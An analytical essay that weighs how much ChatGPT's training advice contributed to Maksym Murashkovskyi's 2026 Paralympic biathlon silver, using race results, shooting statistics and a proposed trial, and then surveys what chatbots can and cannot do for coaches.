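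How much time a skier should give up to shoot better depends on how well he already shoots. If slowing down would raise his hit rate from 90% to 95%, it is worth losing up to 15 seconds at each stop. A skier who already hits 98% can gain at most two percentage points, so he should never give up more than six seconds. The best shooters can therefore ski into the range harder than the others.

The race format also matters. In a sprint, a miss adds only the time needed to ski a penalty loop. If the loop takes about 30 seconds, accuracy must improve by 3.3 points instead of 1.7 to make up for five seconds lost at each stop. A skier should therefore accept slightly more risk at the range in a sprint than in an individual race, and a chatbot's advice doesn't account for this if it recommends the same approach for both.

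It is much harder to find out how many extra targets a skier hits by slowing down. In a 1992 study, Martin Hoffman and colleagues had biathletes shoot after exercising at different intensities. They found that intensity had little effect on accuracy when the biathletes shot lying down, but more when they shot standing. Vision-impaired athletes always shoot lying down, so they may gain less from slowing down than people expect. But the biathletes in the study aimed by sight, while vision-impaired athletes aim by listening to a tone, and heavy breathing might interfere more with that.

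A skier could test this on himself by skiing into the range hard on some days and easing off on others. He would need about 430 shots under each condition, or 86 stops of five shots, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in hit rate from 90% to 95%. That is feasible over a season but not in a week. ChatGPT could keep the tally and do the statistics, which would probably be more useful than general advice about staying calm.

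Shooting time counts toward the total, so a skier who shoots accurately but slowly can lose as much time as he would by missing a target. Liu Zixu, the Chinese winner of the men's sitting race, hit all 20 targets and spent only 1 minute 21 seconds shooting across the four stops. According to the IBU, this alone gained him nearly a minute on his closest rivals.

### How 20 hits won silver

Murashkovskyi ranked only seventh of 13 on time adjusted by the factor for each class, before penalty minutes were added for misses. This time includes the stops at the range, so it doesn't measure skiing speed alone. The table lists the nine fastest in order of this time.

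| Skier | Time before penalties | Misses | Result | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oleksandr Kazik | 30:51.8 | 4 | 34:51.8 | 5 |
| Dang Hesong | 31:31.9 | 0 | 31:31.9 | 1 |
| Lennart Volkert | 32:46.6 | 7 | 39:46.6 | 10 |
| Dmytro Suiarko | 32:51.1 | 1 | 33:51.1 | 3 |
| Nico Messinger | 32:54.8 | 5 | 37:54.8 | 8 |
| Anatolii Kovalevskyi | 33:38.0 | 2 | 35:38.0 | 6 |
| Maksym Murashkovskyi | 33:41.1 | 0 | 33:41.1 | 2 |
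| Anthony Chalençon | 33:45.7 | 6 | 39:45.7 | 9 |
| Iaroslav Reshetynskyi | 34:18.9 | 0 | 34:18.9 | 4 |

The medallists' times match those Bulin took from the competition website. Only Dang, Murashkovskyi and Reshetynskyi hit all their targets. The field missed 41 of 260 shots, a hit rate of 84%. The five skiers who dropped behind Murashkovskyi because of penalties missed 19 between them.

With one miss, Murashkovskyi would have finished in 34:41.1, in fourth place behind Suiarko and Reshetynskyi. With two, he would have been sixth. His silver also depended on his rivals' misses. Suiarko would have won it by 50 seconds without his one miss, and Kazik would have won it with two misses instead of four. Even Kovalevskyi would have beaten Murashkovskyi by three seconds if Kovalevskyi had hit every target.

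These alternatives weren't equally likely. Kazik and Suiarko had each missed seven of 40 shots in the three shorter races at Jakuszyce and the sprint at Tesero. A skier who misses at that rate has about a 70% chance of missing at least three of 20 shots, which is what Murashkovskyi needed from Kazik, and about a 2% chance of hitting all 20. So it wasn't especially lucky for Murashkovskyi that Kazik missed several and Suiarko missed one. Kovalevskyi was the bigger threat, because he had missed only one of his 30 shots in those races.

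Murashkovskyi also had some bad luck, since Dang shot much better than he had at Notschrei in January. IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 12.5 km Individual Competition* (2026), the results sheet from that race, shows that Dang missed eight of 20 targets and came sixth, while Messinger hit all 20 and won. At Tesero, Dang missed none and Messinger missed five. Murashkovskyi would have won gold if Dang had missed three.

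### The chance of hitting all 20

If a skier has the same chance of hitting each target, his chance of hitting all 20 is that figure multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.90^20 = 12%

0.95^20 = 36%

0.98^20 = 67%

A very good shot who hits 95% of his targets still misses at least one in almost two races out of three. Improving from 90% to 98% makes a race without misses more than five times as likely, though the difference may be hard to notice in a single training session.

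Murashkovskyi had been shooting well. At Jakuszyce on 22 January he hit all ten targets and won, according to IBU's *Vision Impaired Men 7.5 km Sprint Competition* (2026). Kazik missed two and finished only 1.8 seconds behind, so that gold medal also depended on shooting. Two days later, Murashkovskyi hit all ten again in the IBU qualification for the sprint pursuit, a two-part race, and came third. He missed one in the final, and IBU's *Vision Impaired Men Sprint Pursuit Final* (2026) lists him fourth. He also reached the podium in the 12.5 km individual on 25 January, but IBU's report on that race doesn't list his misses.

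Adding the eight hits in the Tesero sprint gives 37 out of 40, or 92.5%:

0.925^20 = 21%

By this estimate, he would hit all 20 in about one individual race in five. But 40 shots are too few to be confident about that. A skier with a true hit rate anywhere from about 80% to 98% could plausibly hit 37 of 40, so the chance of a clean race could be anywhere from 1% to 67%. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but they often come together, for instance when a skier lies badly on the mat or the crowd is loud. If misses do cluster, clean races are more common than the average hit rate suggests.

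Murashkovskyi was already shooting accurately before the night of 7 March. He had hit 29 of 30 targets in the three shorter races in January. Long before he began training with ChatGPT, he hit ten out of ten and finished fifth, according to the results of the *Para Biathlon World Championships 7.5km Sprint* (2024). His clean race after two misses in the Tesero sprint was therefore closer to a return to form than a breakthrough.

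### He also skied better than the day before

Shooting doesn't explain all of the difference between seventh place on Saturday and second on Sunday. In the sprint, Murashkovskyi finished in 20:17.9, more than a minute and a half behind Kovalevskyi, who took bronze. Without his two penalty loops, at about 30 seconds each, he would have finished in roughly 19:18 and still been seventh.

The best comparison is with three teammates in his own class, NS3, because their times need no adjusting. The table shows how much slower or faster per kilometre Murashkovskyi was than they were, after subtracting 30 seconds for each penalty loop in the sprint and leaving out the penalty minutes in the individual race.

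| Compared with | Sprint, 7 March | Individual, 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Suiarko | 7.2 seconds slower | 4.0 seconds slower |
| Kovalevskyi | 4.5 seconds slower | 0.2 seconds slower |
| Reshetynskyi | 5.0 seconds slower | 3.0 seconds faster |

He gained on all three, and would have even if each penalty loop had taken 40 seconds. If he had been as far behind them per kilometre on Sunday as on Saturday, he would have been 40 to 101 seconds slower over 12.5 km. Even with 20 hits, he would then have finished fourth or fifth, so he needed the better time as well as the clean shooting to win silver.

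A pacing plan could most plausibly have affected this part of the result. If ChatGPT persuaded him to start more slowly on heavy snow, he may have saved energy for the last laps. But his teammates may have been tired, since Reshetynskyi and Kovalevskyi had won medals the day before, and Suiarko had set out to ski less hard than in the sprint. Murashkovskyi may also have had better skis on Sunday, and the longer race may suit him, since he won his 2023 world championship bronze at the same distance. His lap times would help separate these explanations. If he started slower than his teammates and gained on them later, pacing would be a likely cause, but the lap times still wouldn't show whose idea it was.

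According to Reuters, Murashkovskyi said ChatGPT had helped him with tactics, among other things. In the one published request about tactics, he asks only for general pacing advice, although a single miss would have lost him the medal. He mentions shooting once in the five published requests, when he lists it with technique as something ChatGPT might tell him to monitor during the season. He may have asked for more in the conversations that OpenAI didn't publish. But to coach his shooting in any detail, ChatGPT would have needed a record of his hits and misses, the time he took over each shot and how hard he had skied beforehand, and he included none of these in his request for a race-day plan.

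## How much of the medal can be credited to ChatGPT

ChatGPT deserves credit for the medal only to the extent that Murashkovskyi would have done worse without it. In the BBC report *Ukraine biathlete credits ChatGPT for Paralympic medal*, Falkingham quotes him as saying he would otherwise have stuck to "classical training, as I've always done, with humans". The right comparison is therefore with a season planned by people. Even if ChatGPT wrote half of his training plan, someone else would have written that half without it, so ChatGPT deserves credit only for how much better its version was.

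The table shows how large that difference had to be, based on the results from Tesero and assuming that he would still have hit all 20 targets and his rivals' races would have gone the same way.

| Time ChatGPT saved him | His place without it |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 seconds | 2nd |
| 10 to 37 seconds | 3rd |
| 38 to 70 seconds | 4th |
| More than 70 seconds | 5th or lower |

A benefit of ten seconds, or half a percent, could have decided the colour of his medal, but it would be almost impossible to detect in race results. A larger benefit should show in his record, but there is little sign of one.

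### His results before and during the six months

Murashkovskyi began using ChatGPT around September 2025, between the Pokljuka and Jakuszyce races in this table. The table leaves out some World Cup races.

| Race | Place | Behind the winner | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships, Östersund, January 2023 | 3rd | not listed | not listed |
| World Championships sprint, Prince George, 6 March 2024 | 5th | 1:17.1 | 10 of 10 |
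| World Championships individual, Prince George, 7 March 2024 | 6th | 3:54.2 | 20 of 20 |
| World Cup 10 km, Canada, 13 March 2024 | 5th | 3:15.7 | 20 of 20 |
| World Cup individual, Vuokatti, 14 December 2024 | 6th | 3:08.1 | 18 of 20 |
| Pursuit qualification, Vuokatti, 15 December 2024 | 2nd | 0:04.3 | 9 of 10 |
| World Cup sprint, Tesero, 30 January 2025 | 9th | 2:56.4 | 8 of 10 |
| World Championships pursuit qualification, Pokljuka, 8 February 2025 | 6th | 0:21.6 | 10 of 10 |
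| World Championships pursuit final, Pokljuka, 8 February 2025 | below 6th | not listed | not listed |
| World Championships individual, Pokljuka, 9 February 2025 | below 4th | not listed | not listed |
| World Cup sprint, Jakuszyce, 22 January 2026 | 1st | won by 0:01.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Pursuit qualification, Jakuszyce, 24 January 2026 | 3rd | 0:06.1 | 10 of 10 |
| Pursuit final, Jakuszyce, 24 January 2026 | 4th | 0:56.1 | 9 of 10 |
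| World Cup individual, Jakuszyce, 25 January 2026 | 2nd or 3rd | not listed | not listed |
| Paralympic sprint, Tesero, 7 March 2026 | 7th | 2:40.2 | 8 of 10 |
| Paralympic individual, Tesero, 8 March 2026 | 2nd | 2:09.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Paralympic 20 km ski race, Tesero, 15 March 2026 | 10th | over 5 minutes | no shooting |

He seems to have had no published international results from after the Games as of early December 2026. The distance of the 2023 race is also uncertain. It is usually given as 12.5 km, but *Men´s 10km Middle Sitting* (2023), a results sheet from the international ski federation (FIS), shows that men in the sitting class raced 10 km in Östersund on 25 January, the day Ukrainian media reported his bronze.

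His results clearly improved. In the 2024 and 2025 races listed here, apart from qualifications, he never finished higher than fifth. In early 2026 he won one race, came second in another and reached the podium in one more. If the only change in between had been a new coach, most people would give the coach some of the credit.

His shooting, however, stayed the same. In March 2024, a year and a half before he started using ChatGPT, he hit 50 targets out of 50 in eight days, including 20 in the race covered by *Para Biathlon World Championships 12.5km Individual* (2024) and 20 in the one covered by Kazakhstan Biathlon Union's *10 km Middle Distance Vision Impaired Men* (2024). Adding the four races from the following winter for which his misses are known brings the total to 95 out of 100. During the months he used ChatGPT, he hit 57 out of 60, also 95%.

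With samples this small, his shooting accuracy could have changed by several percentage points in either direction without the change being detectable. Each extra percentage point saves an average of 12 seconds in an individual race, so even a slight improvement could have saved him more time than his margin over Suiarko. But he had shot a perfect race before.

His times suggest gradual improvement. He finished 10.8% behind the winner in the individual race at Prince George, 8.9% behind at Vuokatti nine months later and 6.8% behind at Tesero. About half of that gain came before he started asking ChatGPT for training advice. The rest came over the next 15 months, and he used ChatGPT for six of them. A different man won each race, so these percentages are a rough guide.

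### The January medals

Murashkovskyi also gives ChatGPT part of the credit for his medals at Jakuszyce, according to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Para-Biathlete Credits ChatGPT After Winning Paralympic Silver in Italy*. He won gold in the sprint on 22 January, 1.8 seconds ahead of Kazik and 2.7 seconds ahead of Reshetynskyi. The IBU called it one of the closest races in the history of para biathlon. Kazik missed two targets and Reshetynskyi one, and either of them would have won with one fewer miss.

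Murashkovskyi still skied well that day. He and Kovalevskyi both hit all ten targets, and Murashkovskyi finished 30.7 seconds ahead. A year earlier, in the sprint at Tesero, he would have been about a minute slower than Kovalevskyi even without his two penalty loops.

He came fourth in the sprint pursuit on 24 January, 56.1 seconds behind the winner, Nico Messinger of Germany. IBU's *High Stakes and Tight Finishes on Sprint Pursuit Day in Jakuszyce* reports that Messinger beat his teammate Lennart Volkert by 0.4 seconds, after Ukrainians had taken all three podium places in the sprint.

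Messinger also won the individual race the next day, with perfect shooting. Volkert was third halfway through but missed four targets at the last two stages and dropped to fifth. Reshetynskyi and Murashkovskyi joined Messinger on the podium. The IBU names Reshetynskyi first, so Murashkovskyi was probably third.

These were good results, but against a weaker field than he would meet at the Games. No Chinese skiers finished in the top ten of the sprint or the pursuit final. Dang Hesong had raced at Notschrei earlier in the month, but the Ukrainians skipped that event, so he and Murashkovskyi, who would win gold and silver at Tesero, didn't meet in either World Cup.

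### His teammates

Four other Ukrainians finished directly behind Murashkovskyi on 8 March. They raced on the same snow and belonged to the same national team, so changes in his results relative to theirs are more informative than changes in his times. Nobody has reported that any of them used a chatbot, but nobody seems to have publicly denied it either. If they all used one, comparing him with them would hide any benefit.

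Ukraine's vision-impaired men won eight medals in biathlon and cross-country skiing at the Games. Murashkovskyi won one, and the other four men won seven, including a gold and two silvers for Kazik.

The Paralympic sprint is unusually easy to compare with an earlier race, because a World Cup was held in the same stadium in January 2025. According to the IBU's results, Murashkovskyi and his three teammates in class NS3 each missed as many targets in that race as in the Paralympic sprint.

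| Skier | Misses each time | January 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suiarko | 1 | 19:28.9 | 18:53.7 | 35.2 seconds faster |
| Murashkovskyi | 2 | 20:39.4 | 20:17.9 | 21.5 seconds faster |
| Kovalevskyi | 0 | 18:34.3 | 18:43.8 | 9.5 seconds slower |
| Reshetynskyi | 0 | 18:09.2 | 18:40.1 | 30.9 seconds slower |

The three teammates were 1.7 seconds slower on average, so Murashkovskyi gained 23 seconds on them. But Suiarko gained more, and the changes in the teammates' times differed by over a minute. A skier can easily improve by 23 seconds between two races.

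The individual race suggests the opposite. At Vuokatti in December 2024, Murashkovskyi missed two targets and came sixth, according to the IBU. Here is how he compared with the same three men there and at Tesero, before penalty minutes were added.

| Compared with | Vuokatti, December 2024 | Tesero, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suiarko | 50.8 seconds slower | 50.0 seconds slower |
| Kovalevskyi | 20.2 seconds faster | 3.1 seconds slower |
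| Reshetynskyi | 39.1 seconds faster | 37.8 seconds faster |

Murashkovskyi made little if any progress against his rivals, and Kovalevskyi gained on him. Without his two misses at Vuokatti, he would have finished second in 36:24.1, nine seconds ahead of Suiarko, which is almost exactly what happened at Tesero. He was therefore already fast enough for a similar result nine months before he began training with ChatGPT, if he hit every target.

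He performed well again the next morning, coming second in the pursuit qualification. IBU's results show that he was faster than all three of these teammates before penalties.

The two comparisons give different answers about the medal. If the 23 seconds he gained in the sprint were entirely due to ChatGPT, the same gain per kilometre would be worth 39 seconds over 12.5 km. Without those 39 seconds, he would have finished fourth in 34:19.8, less than a second behind Reshetynskyi. The comparison of individual races suggests he would have won silver anyway. It is probably the better guide because the format was the same, but two races on different snow aren't enough to be sure.

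A week later, Murashkovskyi came tenth of 16 in the 20 km ski race, 2 minutes 46 seconds behind Suiarko, or 8.3 seconds per kilometre, about twice the gap between them on 8 March. If six months of better training had made him a much faster skier, it should have shown in a long race without shooting. But this may not have been his best distance, and both men had already been at the Games for over a week.

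### What else could explain the silver

Murashkovskyi had trained seriously since his teens, and many endurance athletes are still improving at 25, his age when he won the silver. He had won a world championship bronze more than two and a half years before he started using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT improved his training in the last six months, it added to a great deal of earlier work by him and his coaches.

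His partnership with Trush also predates his use of ChatGPT. The results sheets from Prince George list Trush as his guide in March 2024, so by the Games they had raced together for at least two years. It is unclear when they started working together. A pair can keep getting faster for years as the guide learns how closely the skier can follow and how much warning he needs before a bend. This would improve Murashkovskyi's results whatever his training plan.

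Ukraine's national team is exceptionally strong. IPC's *Five takeaways from the Para Biathlon World Championships* (2025) reports that Ukraine won 14 medals in Pokljuka, more than any other country, after winning 22 in para biathlon at the Beijing Paralympics. IBU's *Ukraine's Triple Gold Triumph at Para Biathlon WCH in Pokljuka* (2025) describes how Ukraine's vision-impaired men took the first four places in the pursuit there. A skier on a team like this has fast training partners and people around him who know how to prepare for a big event.

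Kazik's guide, Serhii Kucheriavyi, is also his coach, according to the Vinnytsia Regional Military Administration's *Нові перемоги вінничан на Чемпіонаті світу з парабіатлону!*. Kazik therefore has a coach beside him whenever he skis with his guide, while Murashkovskyi was sometimes at the training base without a coach.

Some strong rivals didn't start at Tesero on 8 March. Two of them, Vitaliy Lukyanenko and Yu Shuang, had won silver and bronze in this event at the previous Games, according to IPC's *Biathlon* (2022). Yu had finished ahead of Murashkovskyi in the Vuokatti qualification, at Tesero in January 2025 and in the IBU qualification at Pokljuka. Murashkovskyi's teammate Ihor Kravchuk, who had beaten him in the individual races at Prince George and Vuokatti, didn't start either. If one of them had raced and finished between Dang and Murashkovskyi, the same performance would have earned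 bronze.

Chance mattered as well. The Ukrainians are so close that their order changes from one individual race to the next. Reshetynskyi was the best of them at Prince George and Kazik at Vuokatti. Kazik won again at Pokljuka, beating Reshetynskyi by three seconds, according to IBU's *Gretsch and Kazik's Triplet Triumph Shines at the Para Biathlon WCH 2025* (2025). Murashkovskyi was the best of them at Tesero. Before that race he had hit 132 of the 140 targets for which results are available, and a skier who shoots at that rate hits all 20 targets in a race about three times in ten.

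Regression to the mean is another reason to expect a better winter in 2026. After a poor season, an athlete's next one tends to be closer to their usual level, whatever they change. Murashkovskyi's 2024–25 season ended disappointingly, with ninth place at Tesero and then no medal in the pursuit or individual race at the World Championships. Athletes often try something new after a season like that. Nothing he has said publicly shows that this was why he turned to ChatGPT, but a before-and-after comparison would still overstate ChatGPT's effect.

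### Where ChatGPT may have helped

ChatGPT was most likely to help where Murashkovskyi had no other help, most clearly with food. His coaches had planned his training before and could have done so again, but the team had no nutritionist and he hadn't been tracking what he ate. If the food totals led him to eat more on hard training days, he would have recovered better, and he probably wouldn't have made that change without ChatGPT.

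The weeks at Sianky without his coach are a second case. Even without ChatGPT, he could have drawn on the years of endurance training experience he described to OpenAI, and he could presumably have phoned his coach. But athletes training alone tend to do too much, and he says ChatGPT sometimes lowered the intensity when he needed to recover. If it kept him from starting the hardest month of the winter tired, half a percent is a plausible estimate of the benefit, since a good taper alone is usually worth at least that much.

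The timing is also consistent with a benefit, since he had one of the best winters of his career. ChatGPT may have helped in ways that these comparisons can't detect, for instance by keeping him healthy in a winter when he would otherwise have fallen ill, or it may have slowed him through a badly planned week that a coach would have caught. Neither effect can be separated in his results from the effects of everything else he did.

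A contribution of several seconds from ChatGPT seems plausible, and more than ten is possible. That could have made the difference between bronze and silver. ChatGPT is much less likely to have turned a skier who would have finished well down the field into a medallist, because he was already capable of second place in December 2024.

### Why winners are poor witnesses

If all 13 men in the race at Tesero had trained with ChatGPT and it had made no difference to anyone, three would still have won medals and could have credited it. Few reporters would have asked the other ten about ChatGPT, even though their experience with it would have been the same.

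Of Murashkovskyi's three races at the Games, only the one in which he won a medal produced international headlines about ChatGPT, although he had also trained with it before finishing seventh on 7 March and tenth on 15 March. OpenAI then contacted him after learning how he had prepared, so his appearance in the newsletter reflects much the same selection as the press coverage.

Other athletes in the sport made equally striking improvements. Dang missed 12 of 30 targets in two races at Notschrei in January and none of 20 at Tesero. Strong winds at Notschrei may explain some of the difference, but it is still far larger than any change in Murashkovskyi's shooting record. Simona Bubenickova, a 17-year-old Czech skier, won on her World Cup debut at Notschrei with 95% accuracy after only six months of biathlon training, according to the IBU. If either had mentioned using a chatbot, their story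 would have been at least as impressive as Murashkovskyi's, but no better evidence that the chatbot helped.

Success stories like this one can't show whether chatbots help athletes unless we also know how many athletes used one and did no better, or did worse. Nobody has counted them. Surveying every athlete at a Games before the first race would be an inexpensive start, but athletes who choose to use a chatbot may still be more curious or diligent than the rest, or have less help from coaches.

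### How to test it fairly

Murashkovskyi could answer part of the question by publishing his dated ChatGPT conversations alongside his training diary and whatever his coach had planned. Readers could then see how many sessions ChatGPT changed and in which direction. If its plans were nearly the same as the coach's, it can't have made much difference to his fitness. If they were very different, the diary would show whether he followed ChatGPT's, but not whether the coach's would have worked better.

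Only a randomised trial could show that. Researchers would recruit competitive cross-country skiers who already have coaches and assign them by lot to two groups for six months, the period Murashkovskyi described:

- The first group would keep their coaches and use ChatGPT for weekly plans, feedback after sessions and food. The researchers would fix the model version and save every conversation.
- The second group would keep their coaches and get printed training plans and a food diary, with a short weekly call so that they received a similar amount of attention.

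The main outcome should be a time trial of about half an hour on an indoor ski machine, done at the start and end of the study. Snow, wax and weather wouldn't affect the results, and vision-impaired skiers could do it without a guide. The people running the test shouldn't know who is in which group. The athletes will know, so the researchers should ask them at the start how much they expect to improve, because believing in a method can make people faster. They should also record days of illness, sessions completed and how often the coach was present, since the benefit may be largest for athletes who often train without a coach.

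The size of the trial depends on how much skiers' times change over six months for other reasons. For a standard trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

16 × (standard deviation of the changes ÷ difference to detect)²

If the changes have a standard deviation of 2%, which is an assumption, detecting a benefit of 1% takes:

16 × (2 ÷ 1)² = 64 skiers per group

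Detecting half a percent, Murashkovskyi's margin over Suiarko, would take 256 per group. Both figures assume that nobody in the second group uses a chatbot, which is unrealistic when everyone has a phone. If a quarter of them use one just as heavily, the measured difference shrinks to three quarters of the true one, and the 1% trial needs:

64 ÷ 0.75² = 114 skiers per group

Allowing for one in ten skiers to drop out, the study would need about 250. Far fewer vision-impaired biathletes compete internationally, so most participants would have to be sighted skiers from clubs in several countries. The researchers could divide the para athletes evenly between the groups, but any separate result for them would be very imprecise.

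A trial would measure the average benefit, and Murashkovskyi might have gained more or less. But if it found a benefit of 1%, equal to 20 seconds of his time at Tesero, the best guess would be that ChatGPT had turned a bronze medal into silver.

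## What chatbots can take over from coaches

After his race at Tesero, Murashkovskyi was asked whether AI would replace human coaches. He replied, "Not completely for five to 10 years. But part of it, definitely." Falkingham reports this as a question about coaches, while Fox News says it also covered psychologists and doctors. The difference matters because a prescription, unlike a training plan, must come from a licensed professional.

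Murashkovskyi's estimate of five to ten years from March 2026 falls between 2031 and 2036. If he is right, athletes will still have human coaches at the next Winter Paralympics, in the French Alps in 2030, and perhaps at the one after that, in Utah in 2034. Neither report quotes a coach in reply, not even his own, who could say how much of the plan ChatGPT wrote.

### The parts of a coach's job

Chatbots already do some of a coach's work, so the forecast that they will take over "part of it" is safe. The table shows roughly how the work divides between chatbots and coaches as of December 2026.

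| Part of the job | What a chatbot can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Draft a season or a week in minutes | Hard sessions, health checks, facts nobody gave it |
| Analysing data | Summarise months of training and sleep | Telling real fatigue from ordinary variation |
| Watching technique | Comment on video or body-tracking data | Correcting a skier on the course |
| Judging fatigue in person | Ask how the athlete feels | Seeing that he looks worse than he says |
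| Trust | Answer patiently at any hour | Noticing that he has stopped writing |
| Responsibility for safety | Warn him and suggest a doctor | Stopping a session or answering for an injury |

Chatbots are closest to taking over the planning of training. In their review, Liu and colleagues report that experts sometimes found it hard to tell AI-written training programmes from human ones. But people often had to revise the AI programmes, partly because the chatbots were weak at screening for health problems. Liu and colleagues found too little evidence to justify letting AI make training decisions alone.

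Technique is harder for a chatbot to coach, though researchers have made progress in sports where cameras can follow the whole movement. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026) describes two systems, MAAIG and CoachMe, that turn three-dimensional records of an athlete's skeleton into written corrections for figure skaters and boxers. A ski course is much bigger than a boxing ring and so harder to film, and a system that compares athletes with a model performance would need examples from skiers who follow a guide. Lee, who trained for a half-marathon with ChatGPT, also notes that it couldn't see him run and that he got its advice afterwards, as text. Words may suit Murashkovskyi better than they suited Lee, because a skier with limited sight may get more from a good spoken description of his technique than from a video.

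In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, people formed about as good a working relationship with a supposed AI coach as with a human one after a single session. A team of professional coaches typed the "AI" coach's replies, and the coaching had nothing to do with sport. The experiment suggests that the label "AI" doesn't put people off, but it didn't test whether software can coach as well as those professionals did or keep an athlete's trust through a bad season.

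Responsibility is the part of coaching least likely to pass to a chatbot. *Ethical examination of AI coaches* defines an AI coach as a fully autonomous system that tracks the trainee and can change its own goals. Murashkovskyi's ChatGPT was nothing like that, since he decided when to ask, what to reveal and whether to follow the answer. He was in effect his own head coach whenever his human coach was away.

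AI could reduce the number of coaches without fully replacing any of them. Suppose a coach spends five hours a week on each of ten athletes, three on plans and data and two in person. If software halves the desk work, each athlete takes 3.5 hours:

50 ÷ 3.5 = 14 athletes

Five coaches could then look after 70 athletes who used to need seven coaches. A federation could also keep all seven and send them to more training camps, in which case a coach might have been with Murashkovskyi at Sianky.

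### A rower who already had a staff

The American rower Liam Corrigan, who won Olympic gold in the men's four in Paris in 2024, described his use of ChatGPT at an event OpenAI posted as *How ChatGPT Helped an Olympian Balance Work, Life, and Training* (2026). While rowing about 28 hours a week and holding a job in finance, he used it for market research, travel, scheduling and food. His estimate that it made everything in his life "10 to 20% easier" refers to convenience rather than boat speed.

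His clearest example is protein. ChatGPT helped him arrive at about a gram a day per pound of body weight, which was more than he had been eating, so he added shakes. For a 200-pound rower:

200 g ÷ 91 kg = 2.2 g per kg

That is slightly above the 1.2 to 2.0 g that Solomon and Laye list for endurance athletes. It is unlikely to hurt a healthy rower, but a nutritionist might have told him that a little less would be enough.

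He also asked about doses of beta-alanine, a supplement that helps muscles cope with acid during hard efforts, and about the research on creatine and sodium bicarbonate. He learned that the studies were small and seldom included elite athletes. This was a good use of a chatbot, since knowing the limits of the research was better than getting a confident answer. Because the evidence was thin, he then decided to experiment on himself, which is riskier for an athlete who is responsible for whatever a supplement contains.

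Corrigan had a nutritionist, a coach for his boat and an athletic director. His fiancée, Natalie Staudacher, called the models "one other voice". Murashkovskyi's team had no nutritionist, so asking a chatbot about nutrition mattered more for him.

Nearly everyone involved in telling this story had some tie to OpenAI. Its editorial director asked the questions, Staudacher was an early employee, and Corrigan is now a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Corrigan's timing is also doubtful. He says ChatGPT became most useful for rowing in the later days of GPT-4 and the early days of o1, but OpenAI released o1 to the public in September 2024, weeks after his Olympic final. Either he had early access or he has mixed up questions from before and after the Games. Even so, he claims much less for ChatGPT than Murashkovskyi does, and says it "will never put in the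 hard miles".

### Two football coaches

Laura Harvey, head coach of the American women's football club Seattle Reign, took tactical advice from ChatGPT in 2025. She first asked it what her team's identity was and wasn't sure the answer was true, according to CBS Sports' *NWSL coach Laura Harvey says she asked AI about soccer tactics*. Then she asked which formation would beat each team in the league. For two opponents it suggested a back five, a line of five defenders, and Harvey said she followed the suggestion.

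Reuters' *Seattle Reign coach Harvey turns to ChatGPT for tactical edge* says the change appears to have worked. A few matches can't establish that, but Harvey used the chatbot sensibly. She had the experience to reject its suggestion, and she could test it in training before risking any points. She told the story on a podcast and had nothing obvious to sell.

The case of Robert Moreno, a former Spain coach, is much less clear. He left the Russian club Sochi in September 2025 after it had taken one point from seven matches. Andrei Orlov, the club's former general director, later alleged that Moreno had relied on ChatGPT for training sessions, travel and transfers. In the most repeated example, Moreno presented a ChatGPT plan for a trip to Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, that would have kept the players awake for 28 hours. According to beIN Sports' *Robert Moreno and the use of ChatGPT that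 defined his time*, club executives spotted the problem, and the team travelled on a revised plan.

Moreno denies the central claim. He wrote in an open letter, quoted in theScore's *Former Spain coach Moreno denies using ChatGPT to manage Sochi*, that he had never relied on AI for match preparation, line-ups or the choice of players. That list doesn't include travel. Both men have reputations to protect after a bad season. ACS's *Football manager denies running club with ChatGPT* gives both versions, but FootballTransfers' *Russian Premier League manager sacked for dependence on ChatGPT* (2026) goes too far when it says club officials have "confirmed" the reason for Moreno's dismissal. One point from seven matches would be enough to get most managers sacked, whether or not they used AI.

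If Orlov's account of the trip is right, each leg of the itinerary may have looked reasonable, but nobody added up the hours without sleep until the executives did. Lee's running plan had the same fault. The individual sessions were sensible, but the weekly total broke the plan's own rule.

### What coaches and athletes say

Surveys suggest that coaches have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for office work. FitBudd's *AI Adoption in Fitness Coaching 2026* (2026) reports that 91% of the fitness coaches it surveyed use AI and 59% use it daily. AZ Big Media's *FitBudd report finds 91% of fitness coaches now use AI* says they named producing content as AI's most valuable use about three times as often as planning workouts. FitBudd sells software to fitness coaches, so it has reason to favor a high adoption figure, but not to play down workout planning.

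The pattern is similar outside sport. The 205 professional coaches surveyed in *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (Haase, 2025) used AI widely for research, writing and administration but much less in their relationships with clients.

In FitBudd's survey, 77% of coaches agreed that AI can never replace a human coach. Coaches' day-to-day choices are better evidence, because people are poor judges of whether their own jobs are replaceable and "never" covers all future AI. Coaches hand over writing and research to AI, where they can correct a mistake before a client sees it, and keep more of the training for themselves.

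Athletes are curious, though fewer have acted on it. In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, 54% of participants followed a structured plan and a quarter of those plans came from AI:

0.54 × 0.25 = 13.5%, or about one athlete in seven

People who used AI plans trusted the technology more, but they may have trusted it before they started. SGI Europe reports that 46% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Strava, an app for recording and sharing workouts, would use AI as a smart coach. The survey covered more than 30,000 people, according to SGB Media's *Strava's Year In Sport Trend Report Highlights Gen Z's Passion For Run*. But the question was about willingness to use AI, and Strava sells this kind of coaching.

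In *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo*, university taekwondo coaches and athletes liked using AI to help design programmes and to monitor and analyse performance. They feared that an AI coach would give wrong programmes, lead to a loss of discipline and have no understanding of emotions. Chatbots have become good at sounding as if they understand emotions, so an athlete may not notice a lack of understanding until something goes wrong.

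Some critics object to AI coaching altogether. *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Episode 88*, a podcast episode from DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry, attacks a plan by football's governing body, FIFA, for teams to use "AI coaches". Its subtitle is "Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots". This is a fair objection to replacing a coach who trains athletes in person, but a weak objection to using a chatbot to work out the nutritional content of a skier's breakfast.

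### What the rules allow

Murashkovskyi told reporters how he had trained, and he had little reason to hide it. FIS's *The International Ski Competition Rules (ICR)* (2023), the joint rule book for para cross-country skiing and para biathlon two seasons before the Games, has articles on licences, equipment, courses, guides and doping. None of its headings concerns AI or how athletes prepare. The IBU has since issued its own para biathlon rules. Sports federations generally regulate the substances athletes take and the equipment they race on, but let them choose their own advisers.

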